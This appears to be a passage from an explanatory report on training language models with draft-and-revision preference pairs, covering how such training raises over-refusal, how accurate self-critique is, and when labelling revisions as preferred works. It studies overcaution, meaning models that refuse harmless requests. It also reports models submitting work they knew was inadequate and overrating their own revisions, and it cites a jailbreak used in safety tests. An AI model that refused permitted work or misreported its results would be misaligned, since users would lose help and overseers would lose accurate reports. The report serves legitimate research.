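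In Hugging Face's worked example, the original answer lists ten ideas for pranking a boss, and the revision replaces them with a warning. The pranks range from a humorous email signature to fake emails, in the boss's name, that ask coworkers to send money. A careful editor would cut the fraud and keep or replace the jokes. But the model's critique is that pranks in general can cause stress or embarrassment, and that the request itself might encourage harmful behavior. Since the reviser works from this example, its other revisions probably contain similar warnings.

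Finally, the rule labels the warning as chosen and the list of pranks as rejected. That order is defensible because some of the pranks are crimes. But the pair doesn't include the answer most users would want, a few harmless pranks, so DPO can't train the model to prefer it. For the request for cuss words, the draft may be the better answer, but the rule still labels it as rejected.

### How a few unhelpful revisions add up

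Suppose a model declines 2% of harmless requests in its drafts and 20% in its revisions. If refusals in drafts and revisions are independent, 1,000 harmless prompts produce 196 pairs in which only the revision is a refusal and 16 in which only the draft is. In the other 788 pairs, both answers are refusals or neither is.

With the automatic label, declining therefore wins 196 times and loses 16 times. If DPO's implicit reward depends only on whether an answer declines, the loss reaches its minimum when

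$$\text{odds of declining after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The trained model declines 20% of harmless requests at $\beta = 1$, the same rate as the revisions, and 75% at $\beta = 0.5$. Real training stops well before this endpoint but moves in the same direction.

A judge could reverse that direction. If it preferred the helpful answer in 90% of the 212 pairs where the two differ, the answer that declines would be preferred in about 21 pairs and rejected in about 191. The trained model would then almost never decline a harmless request.

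The calculation leaves out pairs in which both answers are refusals. Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs can make a model refuse less, so these pairs might offset some of the effect.

### Why refusals spread to safe requests

Even if every prompt in the data were harmful, a model could still learn to refuse harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to harmless wording in harmful prompts. For example, Hugging Face's test prompts include "how do I steal my neighbor's pet?" A model trained to refuse this prompt may associate refusal with questions about a neighbor's pet as well as with stealing. The paper calls such harmless wording a refusal trigger. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers than those they answered.

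The form of a refusal also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the problem. Stock refusal statements in the training data led models to rely on superficial cues and refuse safe requests. Training on the rationales alone reduced these false refusals and rarely made the models less safe.

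Both studies concern safety training in general, not revision-labeled pairs. The second study gives some reason for optimism about revisions, because the prank revision contains only a rationale and no refusal statement, although it still doesn't give the user any of the pranks they asked for.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks consist of safe requests that look unsafe, such as asking how to kill a computer process. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 harder ones.

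An ordinary safety classifier misses over-refusal. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal of a harmless request contains nothing unsafe, so the classifier correctly labels it "safe". That paper searches the answers for typical refusal phrases instead. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a language model classify each answer as a direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal. The prank warning would probably count as an indirect refusal, but a search for phrases like "I can't" would miss it.

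Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. Across 7,664 harmless, controversial and harmful prompts, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on a refusal in 20.9% of cases. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase count was too low, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because the model refused more conversationally.

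Jordan tested six models in August 2026 with one answer per prompt, and counted a refusal only when both judges agreed. These are the shares of safe prompts that the models refused:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject (a newer, harder set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
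| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now so easy that these models score about the same on it, but their scores still differ on the harder sets. The table also leaves out requests that a separate classifier blocked. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, nearly three times as many prompts as the model itself refused. Preference training doesn't change such a classifier, so a study of training data has to count its blocks separately from the model's refusals. Anthropic's Fable 5 also has separate safeguards, which Anthropic says sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

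Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. In Anthropic's own 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 benign prompts five times each, and the model refused 91.7% of the time. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the benchmark's prompts, including the borderline ones.

These figures describe finished products that went through many kinds of training, so none of them is evidence about the automatic label. They do show that a developer who tests only on easy prompts could miss a serious over-refusal problem.

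### What Hugging Face's tests could detect

Hugging Face expected that revisions might make its model less useful and mixed in UltraChat, a set of helpful conversations, during fine-tuning. But adding 15% of the constitutional data raised the fine-tuned model's helpfulness score on MT-Bench from about 6.25 to 6.38, and adding more raised it further. The team thinks this is probably because Mistral-7B-Instruct, which wrote the revisions, was a strong model. Scores varied more after DPO, but the team found no evidence of a significant loss.

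The MT-Bench result is evidence against a general collapse in helpfulness, but it is weak evidence about over-refusal. MT-Bench covers topics such as writing, math and coding, and hardly any of its questions look dangerous, so a model could refuse every question about pranks without lowering its score.

For safety, the team counted how many of ten provocative prompts each model handled without undesirable content. It tried them plain, with a safety instruction, with the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, and with both:

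| Model | Plain | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without constitutional data | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on revisions | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| The same, then DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned on sarcastic revisions | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, then DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

A model that refused every request would score 10 in every column. One prompt asks how to keep track of a spouse's whereabouts. A model could help harmlessly by suggesting that the couple agree to share their locations, but that answer would score no higher than a refusal.

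The ordinary constitutional model scored the same with and without DPO, but the test is too coarse to establish that the revision-labeled pairs added nothing. Both models already had the maximum score on plain prompts, and a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

With the sarcastic revisions, DPO seemed to change the model. It resisted the jailbreak on 9 prompts rather than 7, but the team found it "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the fine-tuned version instead. This suggests that DPO exaggerated the tone of the revisions, but not necessarily that it made the model refuse more.

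The DPO data for the sarcastic model also included UltraFeedback's judged pairs, so even a proper over-refusal test of that model would measure the effect of the whole mixture, not of the revision-labeled pairs alone.

### Refusals written by people and by the model

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how the choice of refusal text affected how often a model refused. They were training a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters at the video platform Bilibili. To teach it to refuse unsafe requests, they built preference pairs in two ways. Both always used a refusal as the chosen answer and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one.

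The first set of refusals came from a collection written by people. In the published example, a user asks how to create a harmful computer virus, and the chosen answer is an apology for not being able to answer "this question for now", followed by an invitation to ask something else. For the second set, the developers instructed the model to refuse. Given the same request, it replied that it can't provide guidance for creating computer viruses.

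Li and colleagues report that the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, in which the model lost abilities it already had. They used the model's own refusals instead because those had neither side effect. They attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, so training had to push the model further from its usual way of writing.

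Another possible explanation is that the human-written refusal is generic, while the model's own refusal is specific to the request. The human-written one never mentions viruses and would fit any request, so a model could easily learn to use it for all of them. This would be consistent with *Refuse without Refusal*, which found that stock refusal statements encourage reliance on superficial cues. The published example doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the report gives no refusal rates for either set.

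Neither set pairs a draft with its revision, but both label answers by origin, so the comparison is still informative. Over-refusal changed while the labeling rule stayed the same, so the rule can't be the only cause. The result also favors having a model revise its own drafts, since its revisions should have low perplexity. Revisions by a stronger outside model may be further from the first model's usual writing, and stock refusals could cause problems regardless of their source.

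### Evasive answers that people preferred

The best evidence against blaming revisions for over-refusal comes from an earlier Anthropic assistant, which was trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It often shut down sensitive conversations. Asked why prisons are "full of Black and Brown people", it replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content." It also declined to suggest a good career path for a woman.

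Bai and colleagues traced this over-refusal to the crowdworkers who compared the model's answers. The instructions asked them to choose the more harmless answer, and few answers are more harmless than a canned refusal. People judged these pairs, so having someone compare the answers doesn't prevent over-refusal if the judge rewards it.

Bai and colleagues made avoiding evasive answers a goal of Constitutional AI, and the revisions they read were rarely evasive. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision refuses and advises against theft, but it also addresses the likely problem behind the request by suggesting assistance programs or food banks for someone who can't afford groceries.

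Later rounds kept the suggestion of assistance and made the lecture longer. After a critique that the answer should discourage theft more strongly, the third revision added that theft would harm the user and others, and ended with "Please do not commit a crime." If each revision were labeled as better than the version before it, training would reward the added lecture.

Bai and colleagues report that the final constitutional model was "virtually never evasive". It answered the question about prisons by discussing racial bias in criminal justice, and it suggested a range of careers for the woman. A cautious model might refuse both questions, so these answers are some evidence against over-refusal. But the team chose the examples and didn't measure refusals on a large set of safe requests.

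Anthropic's training also differed from the open recipe in ways that should reduce over-refusal. A 52-billion-parameter model wrote the revisions, and developers never trained against the drafts. During fine-tuning, about 27% of the examples were ordinary answers to harmless prompts. In the second stage, human comparisons for helpfulness made up more than 40% of the preference data. The lack of evasiveness is therefore a good reason to train a model to imitate revisions, but not to label them automatically as preferred.

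### Instruction, prompt mix or label

The revision instruction, the mix of harmless prompts and the label can each change the outcome in the earlier calculation. Suppose a better-worded instruction leads revisions to decline 4% of harmless requests instead of 20%. With the automatic label and $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model then declines about 8% of them instead of 75%. The label does less damage because fewer bad revisions are marked as preferred.

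Some practical evidence suggests that prompt wording matters. While developing their prompts, Chacón Menke and Tan found that the model sometimes flagged and changed harmless answers. They prevented this by listing the harmful categories explicitly and telling the model to refuse only "if necessary". They say they arrived at this wording through repeated trial and error, but they give no figures and didn't train a model on the revisions.

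Adding harmless prompts helps only if the new pairs compare a helpful answer with a refusal. In the original calculation, adding 180 pairs in which the helpful answer is preferred would give refusals 196 wins and 196 losses, and the model would keep refusing 2% of harmless requests. Adding 10,000 pairs that each compare two helpful answers would leave the ratio of refusal wins to losses at 196 to 16. General preference data such as UltraFeedback probably contains few refusals of harmless requests, so it may protect a model's general helpfulness but do little about over-refusal. Fine-tuning on helpful answers, by contrast, trains the model to answer without needing refusals for comparison.

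A judge can only correct pairs that contain a helpful answer. Zhang's model lost helpfulness after training on judged pairs. In one of Zhang's examples, the prompt is a harmless history question about which bank robbers were most effective and got away with it. One of the two sampled answers is a refusal to provide any information, and the other is a warning that bank robbery is a serious crime. The pair could not teach the model to name a bank robber, whichever answer GPT-4o preferred. As with the repeated emojis, fine-tuning on revisions may have made the model's answers unhelpful before GPT-4o labeled any pairs.

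No published experiment appears to compare refusal rates after training on revision-labeled and judged pairs made from the same prompts. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. They trained a model with DPO on the same 465 pairs under two sets of labels. For both sets, a language model described the prompt and the answers, and fixed rules that rank an unjustified refusal low turned the description into labels. For one set, the language model classified each prompt once and kept that classification for both answers. For the other, it classified the prompt again with each answer, so it could treat the same request as harmless with one answer and sensitive with the other.

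They measured refusals on 1,319 benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts, averaging over five training runs:

| Labels | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% |
| Prompt classified once for both answers | 40.8% |
| Prompt classified again with each answer | 43.8% |

Refusals of toxic prompts did not differ detectably between the two sets of labels. Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory, but it suggests that changing only the labels can shift over-refusal by about three percentage points. Both sets of labels depend on the content of the answers, so a labeling rule that ignores content could have a much larger effect, especially on pairs where most revisions are refusals.

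## How the quality of self-critique limits what the data can teach

A model that criticizes its own drafts can overlook faults, and its training data may then fail to show them. The argument that this limits what revision-labeled pairs can teach has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A pair shows a fault only if the critic noticed it in the draft and the reviser repaired it.
2. Preference training teaches a model the differences between chosen and rejected answers.
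3. So the model never learns to avoid faults that the critic never notices.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "Critique-Revision Gap" for a similar limit on Constitutional AI. The method succeeds only when the revision scores strictly higher than the draft.

### A worked example

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a paper about correcting video captions, specifies that critiques should be accurate, complete and constructive. An inaccurate critique objects to something that isn't wrong, an incomplete one misses a fault, and an unconstructive one points out a fault without explaining how to fix it.

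Suppose that 40% of drafts are flawed. The critic notices 70% of the flaws, and the reviser repairs 90% of those. The critic also raises a false alarm about 50% of the sound drafts, and 40% of the resulting revisions damage the answer. The pairs then divide as follows:

| Draft | What happens | Share of pairs | Revision compared with draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | The critic notices and the reviser repairs the flaw. | 25.2% | Better |
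| Flawed | The critic notices the flaw but the repair fails. | 2.8% | About equal |
| Flawed | The critic misses the flaw. | 12% | About equal |
| Sound | A false alarm leads to damage. | 12% | Worse |
| Sound | A false alarm leads to a harmless change. | 18% | About equal |
| Sound | The critic finds nothing wrong. | 30% | About equal |

In total, 25% of revisions are better, 12% are worse and 63% are about equal. The rule labels all of them as better.

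These shares depend heavily on how many drafts are flawed. If only 10% are, the same critic and reviser make 6% of answers better and 18% worse. The two shares are equal when 24% of drafts are flawed. A critic that is useful on provocative prompts can therefore do more harm than good on harmless ones, or after the drafting model has improved.

The effect on the trained model also depends on the kind of damage false alarms cause. If they introduce the same fault the critic is looking for, that fault appears only in the rejected answer in 25.2% of pairs and only in the chosen answer in 12%. By the formula used earlier for refusals, DPO at $\beta = 0.5$ would lower the share of faulty answers from 40% to 13%, although 27% of the revisions themselves are faulty. If false alarms instead cause a new kind of damage, such as deleted help, that damage appears only in chosen answers, so training encourages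 it while still reducing the original fault.

Missed flaws do less harm if the critic misses them at random. A critic that catches seven in ten insults and seven in ten factual errors produces many corrected examples of both, so a model can learn to avoid both. A critic that catches every insult and no factual errors could have the same overall detection rate, but its data would contain no corrected factual errors.

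### Repairs without an accurate critique

A model does not always have to name a fault in its critique to fix it, though it may still have to notice the fault. Bai and colleagues compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written directly from the draft. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference in large models. This helps explain how their 52-billion-parameter model could write inaccurate or overstated critiques and still produce more harmless answers. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

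Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, also compared revising with and without a critique, at OpenAI. They trained models to summarize a given aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize and improve the summaries. Large models improved their summaries with or without a critique, while small models barely improved theirs either way. Revising after a critique seemed to work better than revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful.

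A preference pair can show a fault that no critique mentioned, as long as the revision avoids it for some other reason. The pairs can teach a model to avoid a fault if it appears less often in revisions than in drafts. A written critique is one way to make the fault less common in revisions, but a large model may not need one.

### What critics miss

Saunders and colleagues also measured how often critics overlook a known flaw. They asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other people then looked for problems, some with the help of eight model-written critiques. People without the critiques found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those with them found it 45% of the time and so still missed more than half of the flaws.

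A model may also detect a flaw that it can't explain. To study this, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people rated how serious the problem was. If the first method picks better answers, the model has relevant knowledge that its critiques leave out.

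The first method picked better answers for summaries and a logic task but did worse for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the difference did not shrink in larger models. The researchers caution that a model might partly be recognizing whose writing style an answer resembles, which would let it predict flaws without identifying any.

Chacón Menke and Tan found a similar split in Qwen 2.5's safety knowledge. After they disabled the model's tendency to refuse, it almost always answered "no" on a test that asks whether an action is wrong, and scored 53.7%, where guessing gives 50%. But it scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. Its failure to identify harm in its own drafts may therefore come partly from the open-ended question format. Disabling refusals also damaged this model more than the others, so an ordinary Qwen model might be a better critic.

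A model's readiness to correct an error also depends on where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of errors corrected in the model's own answer}}{\text{share of errors corrected in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 40% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 50%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, so they often could correct the error but did not.

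This result probably overstates the problem for constitutional critique. Tsui let the model continue its own answer without asking for a review, whereas constitutional critique explicitly prompts the model to look for faults. That prompt may work much like "Wait".

Some measurements are more favorable to critics. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, gave models a constitution of 10 or 12 principles before they wrote their drafts. Each model then rated its draft from 1 to 5 on every principle, and criticized and revised it only if a rating fell below 3. GPT-4.1 judged how often the drafts and the final answers violated a principle:

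| Model | Constitution | Violations in drafts | Violations in final answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 principles | 7.7% | 3.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 principles | 10.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 principles | 47.3% | 13.3% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 principles | 16.9% | 6.0% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 12 principles | 4.0% | 2.9% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 10 principles | 13.8% | 7.7% | 45% |

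For comparison, the reviser in the worked example repairs 63% of flaws. Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at identifying violations than at avoiding them. The results support this because the models revised only the drafts they had flagged.

However, some of the principles were easy to check. One requires a historical parallel from a non-Western context, and a critic can immediately tell whether an answer includes it. The judge may also miss the same violations as the models it judged, especially GPT-4.1 Mini, and those violations would not appear in the table.

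### Failed repairs and false alarms

Even a model that detects every flaw in its answer may fail to fix them. Llama 3.1's tendency to add warnings to harmful answers is one example. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to find dead links in their own answers, but GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Some invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead, compared with 0.6% for the stronger GPT-5.1.

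Stronger models can also submit work that they know is inadequate. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask for help, reports that Claude often recognized that it couldn't complete a task but submitted its work anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead misjudged its own work in 24% of its reasoning failures on database tasks, typically by considering the result adequate despite evidence that it wasn't. A constitutional critic that misjudged its work as Gemini did would miss the fault, while one that behaved like Claude might describe the fault accurately and still leave it in the revision.

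False alarms are hard to avoid if the prompt assumes that something is wrong. Saunders and colleagues required a critique of every answer, including those in which people found no flaw, which made up more than 30% of the best models' answers. The small models did especially badly when they also had to use these critiques to revise.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) provides some evidence about false alarms in GPT-5.2, a recent frontier model. When asked "Are you sure?" about 20 questions it had answered correctly, the model changed four answers (20%) to wrong ones. More compliant models changed none. The paper attributes such changes to the suggestion that the earlier answer was wrong. When given criticism of its reasoning without this suggestion, GPT-5.2 kept all of its correct answers.

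Constitutional critique prompts often contain the same kind of suggestion. But four changed answers are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the questions did not involve a constitution. No published study appears to measure both misses and false alarms when a current frontier model critiques its own drafts under a constitution.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they revise. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Reflect*, five models decided whether to keep or revise each draft. On the same kind of difficult prompts, the share of drafts revised ranged from 21% to 99% across the models. A developer who always labels the revision as preferred could therefore get mostly unchanged answers from one model and mostly rewritten ones from another.

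The follow-up also shows that developers can train a model to be a better critic. The researchers first fine-tuned models on examples of critique and revision, mostly written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that compared each revision with its draft. The reward also depended on the quality of the draft, so a model couldn't succeed by writing a bad draft and then fixing it.

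A separate judge preferred the trained models' final answers to the prompted critics' in 67% to 87% of comparisons on principles that were not in the training data. The trained models revised more than 90% of their drafts, which might have accounted for this advantage, so the researchers also compared only cases where both versions had revised. The judge preferred the trained models' answers in 55% to 83% of those cases, though for the two Olmo models this smaller advantage was within the margin of error.

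Training worked even without a stronger model as the judge. When Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned from the judgments of its own earlier version, its answers won 80% of comparisons with the prompted critic's. The win rate was 64% after the initial fine-tuning alone and 87% after training with a stronger judge. A model's own comparisons can therefore produce improvements that its prompted critiques did not. This fits the finding that models sometimes have more information about an answer's flaws than their written critiques contain. The improvement also depends on a judge that compares the answers, and automatically labeling the revision as preferred skips that comparison.

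### When the critic overrates its own revision

A critic may also believe that a revision has fixed something when it hasn't. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models improve their own translations, texts and math solutions over repeated rounds. The model accepted a new version only if its own score for that version was higher than for the previous one. The researchers measured self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true quality of the answer:

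$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{model's score}_i - \text{true score}_i\big)$$

Their example is a sentence in Yoruba about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 misread both the number and the change in the animals' health. Scores run from −25 to 0, and 0 means that the translation has no errors:

| Version | GPT-4's translation | GPT-4's own score | Human score |
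|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
| Second revision | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

The second revision has the same errors as the draft, but GPT-4 judged it perfect. The changes were superficial. The speaker "added" something in the draft, "clarified" it in the first revision and "elaborated" in the second.

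Human ratings of a larger sample showed the same trend. Over ten rounds, GPT-4's average overrating of its translations rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve. The ratings came from one graduate student, who rated 50 examples for each model, but an automatic measure of translation quality gave the same result.

Self-bias makes a critic less useful as a check on the label. The model accepted these revisions because it preferred them to the earlier versions, so if it also judged the preference pairs, it would often label the revision as preferred, just as the rule does. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

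In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for another bias, a reluctance among models to accept corrections to their own work. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. For each draft that broke an instruction, they found an edit that fixed the problem without breaking another. They asked the model that had written the draft and a model from another family whether to accept the edit.

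Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study found no sign that models are more likely to reject valid edits to their own writing. When the writers rejected an edit, they almost always cited a flaw in it rather than a preference for the original. The other models varied in strictness, which makes the results for individual models hard to interpret.

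The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. Guey and Bougault gave the models a correct edit for a specific fault, so the models didn't have to find the fault or write the correction. In the other study, GPT-4 had to do both for its own translation and then judge whether it had succeeded. Models may accept good corrections but still be bad at producing them. Guey and Bougault also used smaller models and simple instructions, so their results provide little evidence about revisions that involve tone or moral judgment.

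### What drafts and revisions have in common

The premise that preference training teaches differences has an important consequence. If a draft and its revision are both good in the same way, the pair doesn't teach that quality. An experiment in *Reflect* may illustrate this. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 Mini on revisions in two ways and then tested whether it followed the 12 principles without having the constitution in its prompt. The scores run from 1 to 5:

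| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.68 |
| DPO on 1,364 revision-labeled pairs | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,664 revisions alone | 4.60 |

DPO on the pairs taught the model almost nothing, even though the revisions were good enough to teach it almost everything through fine-tuning. This is probably because the model had the constitution in its context when it wrote the drafts. On the paper's main test prompts, such drafts already averaged 4.55, compared with 4.65 for the final answers. Both answers in a pair therefore followed most of the principles and differed only by the last small improvement.

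The training settings may also have contributed to the failure. The DPO run used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1, compared with 2 for fine-tuning, and ran for two epochs rather than three. A stronger DPO run might have changed the model more, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the failure came from the pairs.

### Learning from faults that nobody noticed

There is good evidence that a model can learn from faults that no critic identified. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a consistent difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers can improve a model even if it could already write answers as good as the chosen ones. The model can learn a direction of improvement from the difference and continue in that direction beyond both answers.

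They first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. The researchers trained it on answers that had only two or three:

| Training data | Headings per answer after training |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
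| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model imitate the answers, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. The process that lets a model surpass its training data can therefore also exaggerate a quirk of its revisions.

The researchers then applied the idea to general ability. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned chat model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Two smaller models answered each prompt, and the answer from the larger of the two was always labeled as preferred. Nobody compared the answers or identified any faults. After DPO, the results were:

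| Preference data | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with stronger models and GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train. The 1.5B model averaged only 45.8, but its answers still improved the trained model when paired with worse ones. Labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's choices 80.5% of the time and worked about as well as GPT-4o's labels overall. This gives some support to labeling by origin, although each pair came from two different models rather than from a draft and its revision.

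If the weaker model gets more facts wrong than the stronger one, preferring the stronger model's answers teaches accuracy, even if nobody identifies the errors. The argument about critique quality therefore fails for any fault that is consistently more common in the rejected answers.

A difference in average quality between the chosen and rejected answers isn't always enough to improve a model. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those by the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than what the model being trained can write, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

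The same process can work for self-revision if the revision is better for reasons the critique doesn't mention. A model may check its facts more carefully just because someone asked for a better answer. If its revisions then contain fewer factual errors than its drafts, DPO can teach accuracy even though every critique was about tone. But the improvement has to be consistent, and critiques that flag nonexistent problems make it less so when they lead the model to damage sound drafts.

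### Why shared blind spots remain

Delta learning doesn't help with a fault that is equally common in drafts and revisions. In the heading experiment, when both answers had three headings, the model continued to write about six because the answers in each pair didn't differ in the number of headings.

A theorem by Geng and colleagues makes the point more precise. They represent a simple yes-or-no classifier as a direction in a space with many dimensions. The closer its direction is to the true direction $\theta^*$, the more accurate the classifier is. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and three classifiers: the student, the teacher that supplies the chosen answers and the teacher that supplies the rejected ones. Training moves the student, on average, along the difference between the two teachers, $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$ (with both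 scaled to length one). The student can improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle \;>\; 0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. The first term is the useful signal from the teachers' difference in accuracy. The second is the harm done when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, the errors of unrelated teachers rarely line up with the student's, so most pairs of teachers with a gap in accuracy will do.

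In self-revision, the student supplies the rejected answers itself, so $\theta_r = \theta_0$. Suppose that its error consists of a part $u$ that revision removes and a separate part $s$ that revision leaves alone. Then

$$\theta_0 = \alpha_0\theta^* + u + s, \qquad \theta_c = \alpha_c\theta^* + s, \qquad v = (\alpha_c - \alpha_0)\,\theta^* - u$$

The shared error $s$ cancels out of $v$. The student still becomes more accurate, because training strengthens the correct part of its direction and reduces $u$. In this simple model, $s$ also matters less as the correct part grows. A language model might similarly become more careful in general and make fewer errors that its critic can't detect. But the pairs don't specifically target those errors, and if the reviser exaggerates one of the student's existing errors, training would reinforce that error.

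How large the shared part is for real models depends on why they miss faults. Besides inserting errors, Tsui collected errors in math and factual claims that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may simply not have known the right answer in the remaining cases. A critique request might raise these figures somewhat, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. (A reviser from another model family may have different blind spots, though it also brings its own style.)

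Training on revisions may even create new blind spots. When Bell and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models through self-evaluation and revision again, the final answers could be worse than those from the original model. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to name the principles and imitate the structure of a good answer. A draft that looked aligned could then pass the model's own evaluation and never receive a critique.

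## Experiments in which the automatic label worked

A reviser stronger than the model being trained can repair faults that the trained model would miss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues relied on this in their method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). They had GPT-4-turbo revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labeled every revision as preferred. CLAIR produced the best published result for the automatic label, a gain of 7.65 percentage points on a test of hard questions. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gained at most 0.55 points on that test, so the label alone doesn't explain the success.

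### Small edits by a stronger model

In the CLAIR prompt, GPT-4-turbo plays a teacher who must "minimally improve" a student's answer and copy every part that needs no correction. It must not hint that the answer is a revision, which should prevent the telltale openings that Hugging Face found. GPT-4-turbo critiques the answer by reasoning about what to improve before it rewrites, but it isn't given a constitution.

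From the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the team built four datasets:

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's draft | 43% | 1,108 |
| Judged, Llama's answers | The better of two Llama answers, according to GPT-4-turbo | The other one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Judged, other models' answers | The winner already recorded in UltraFeedback | The loser | 18% | 1,203 |
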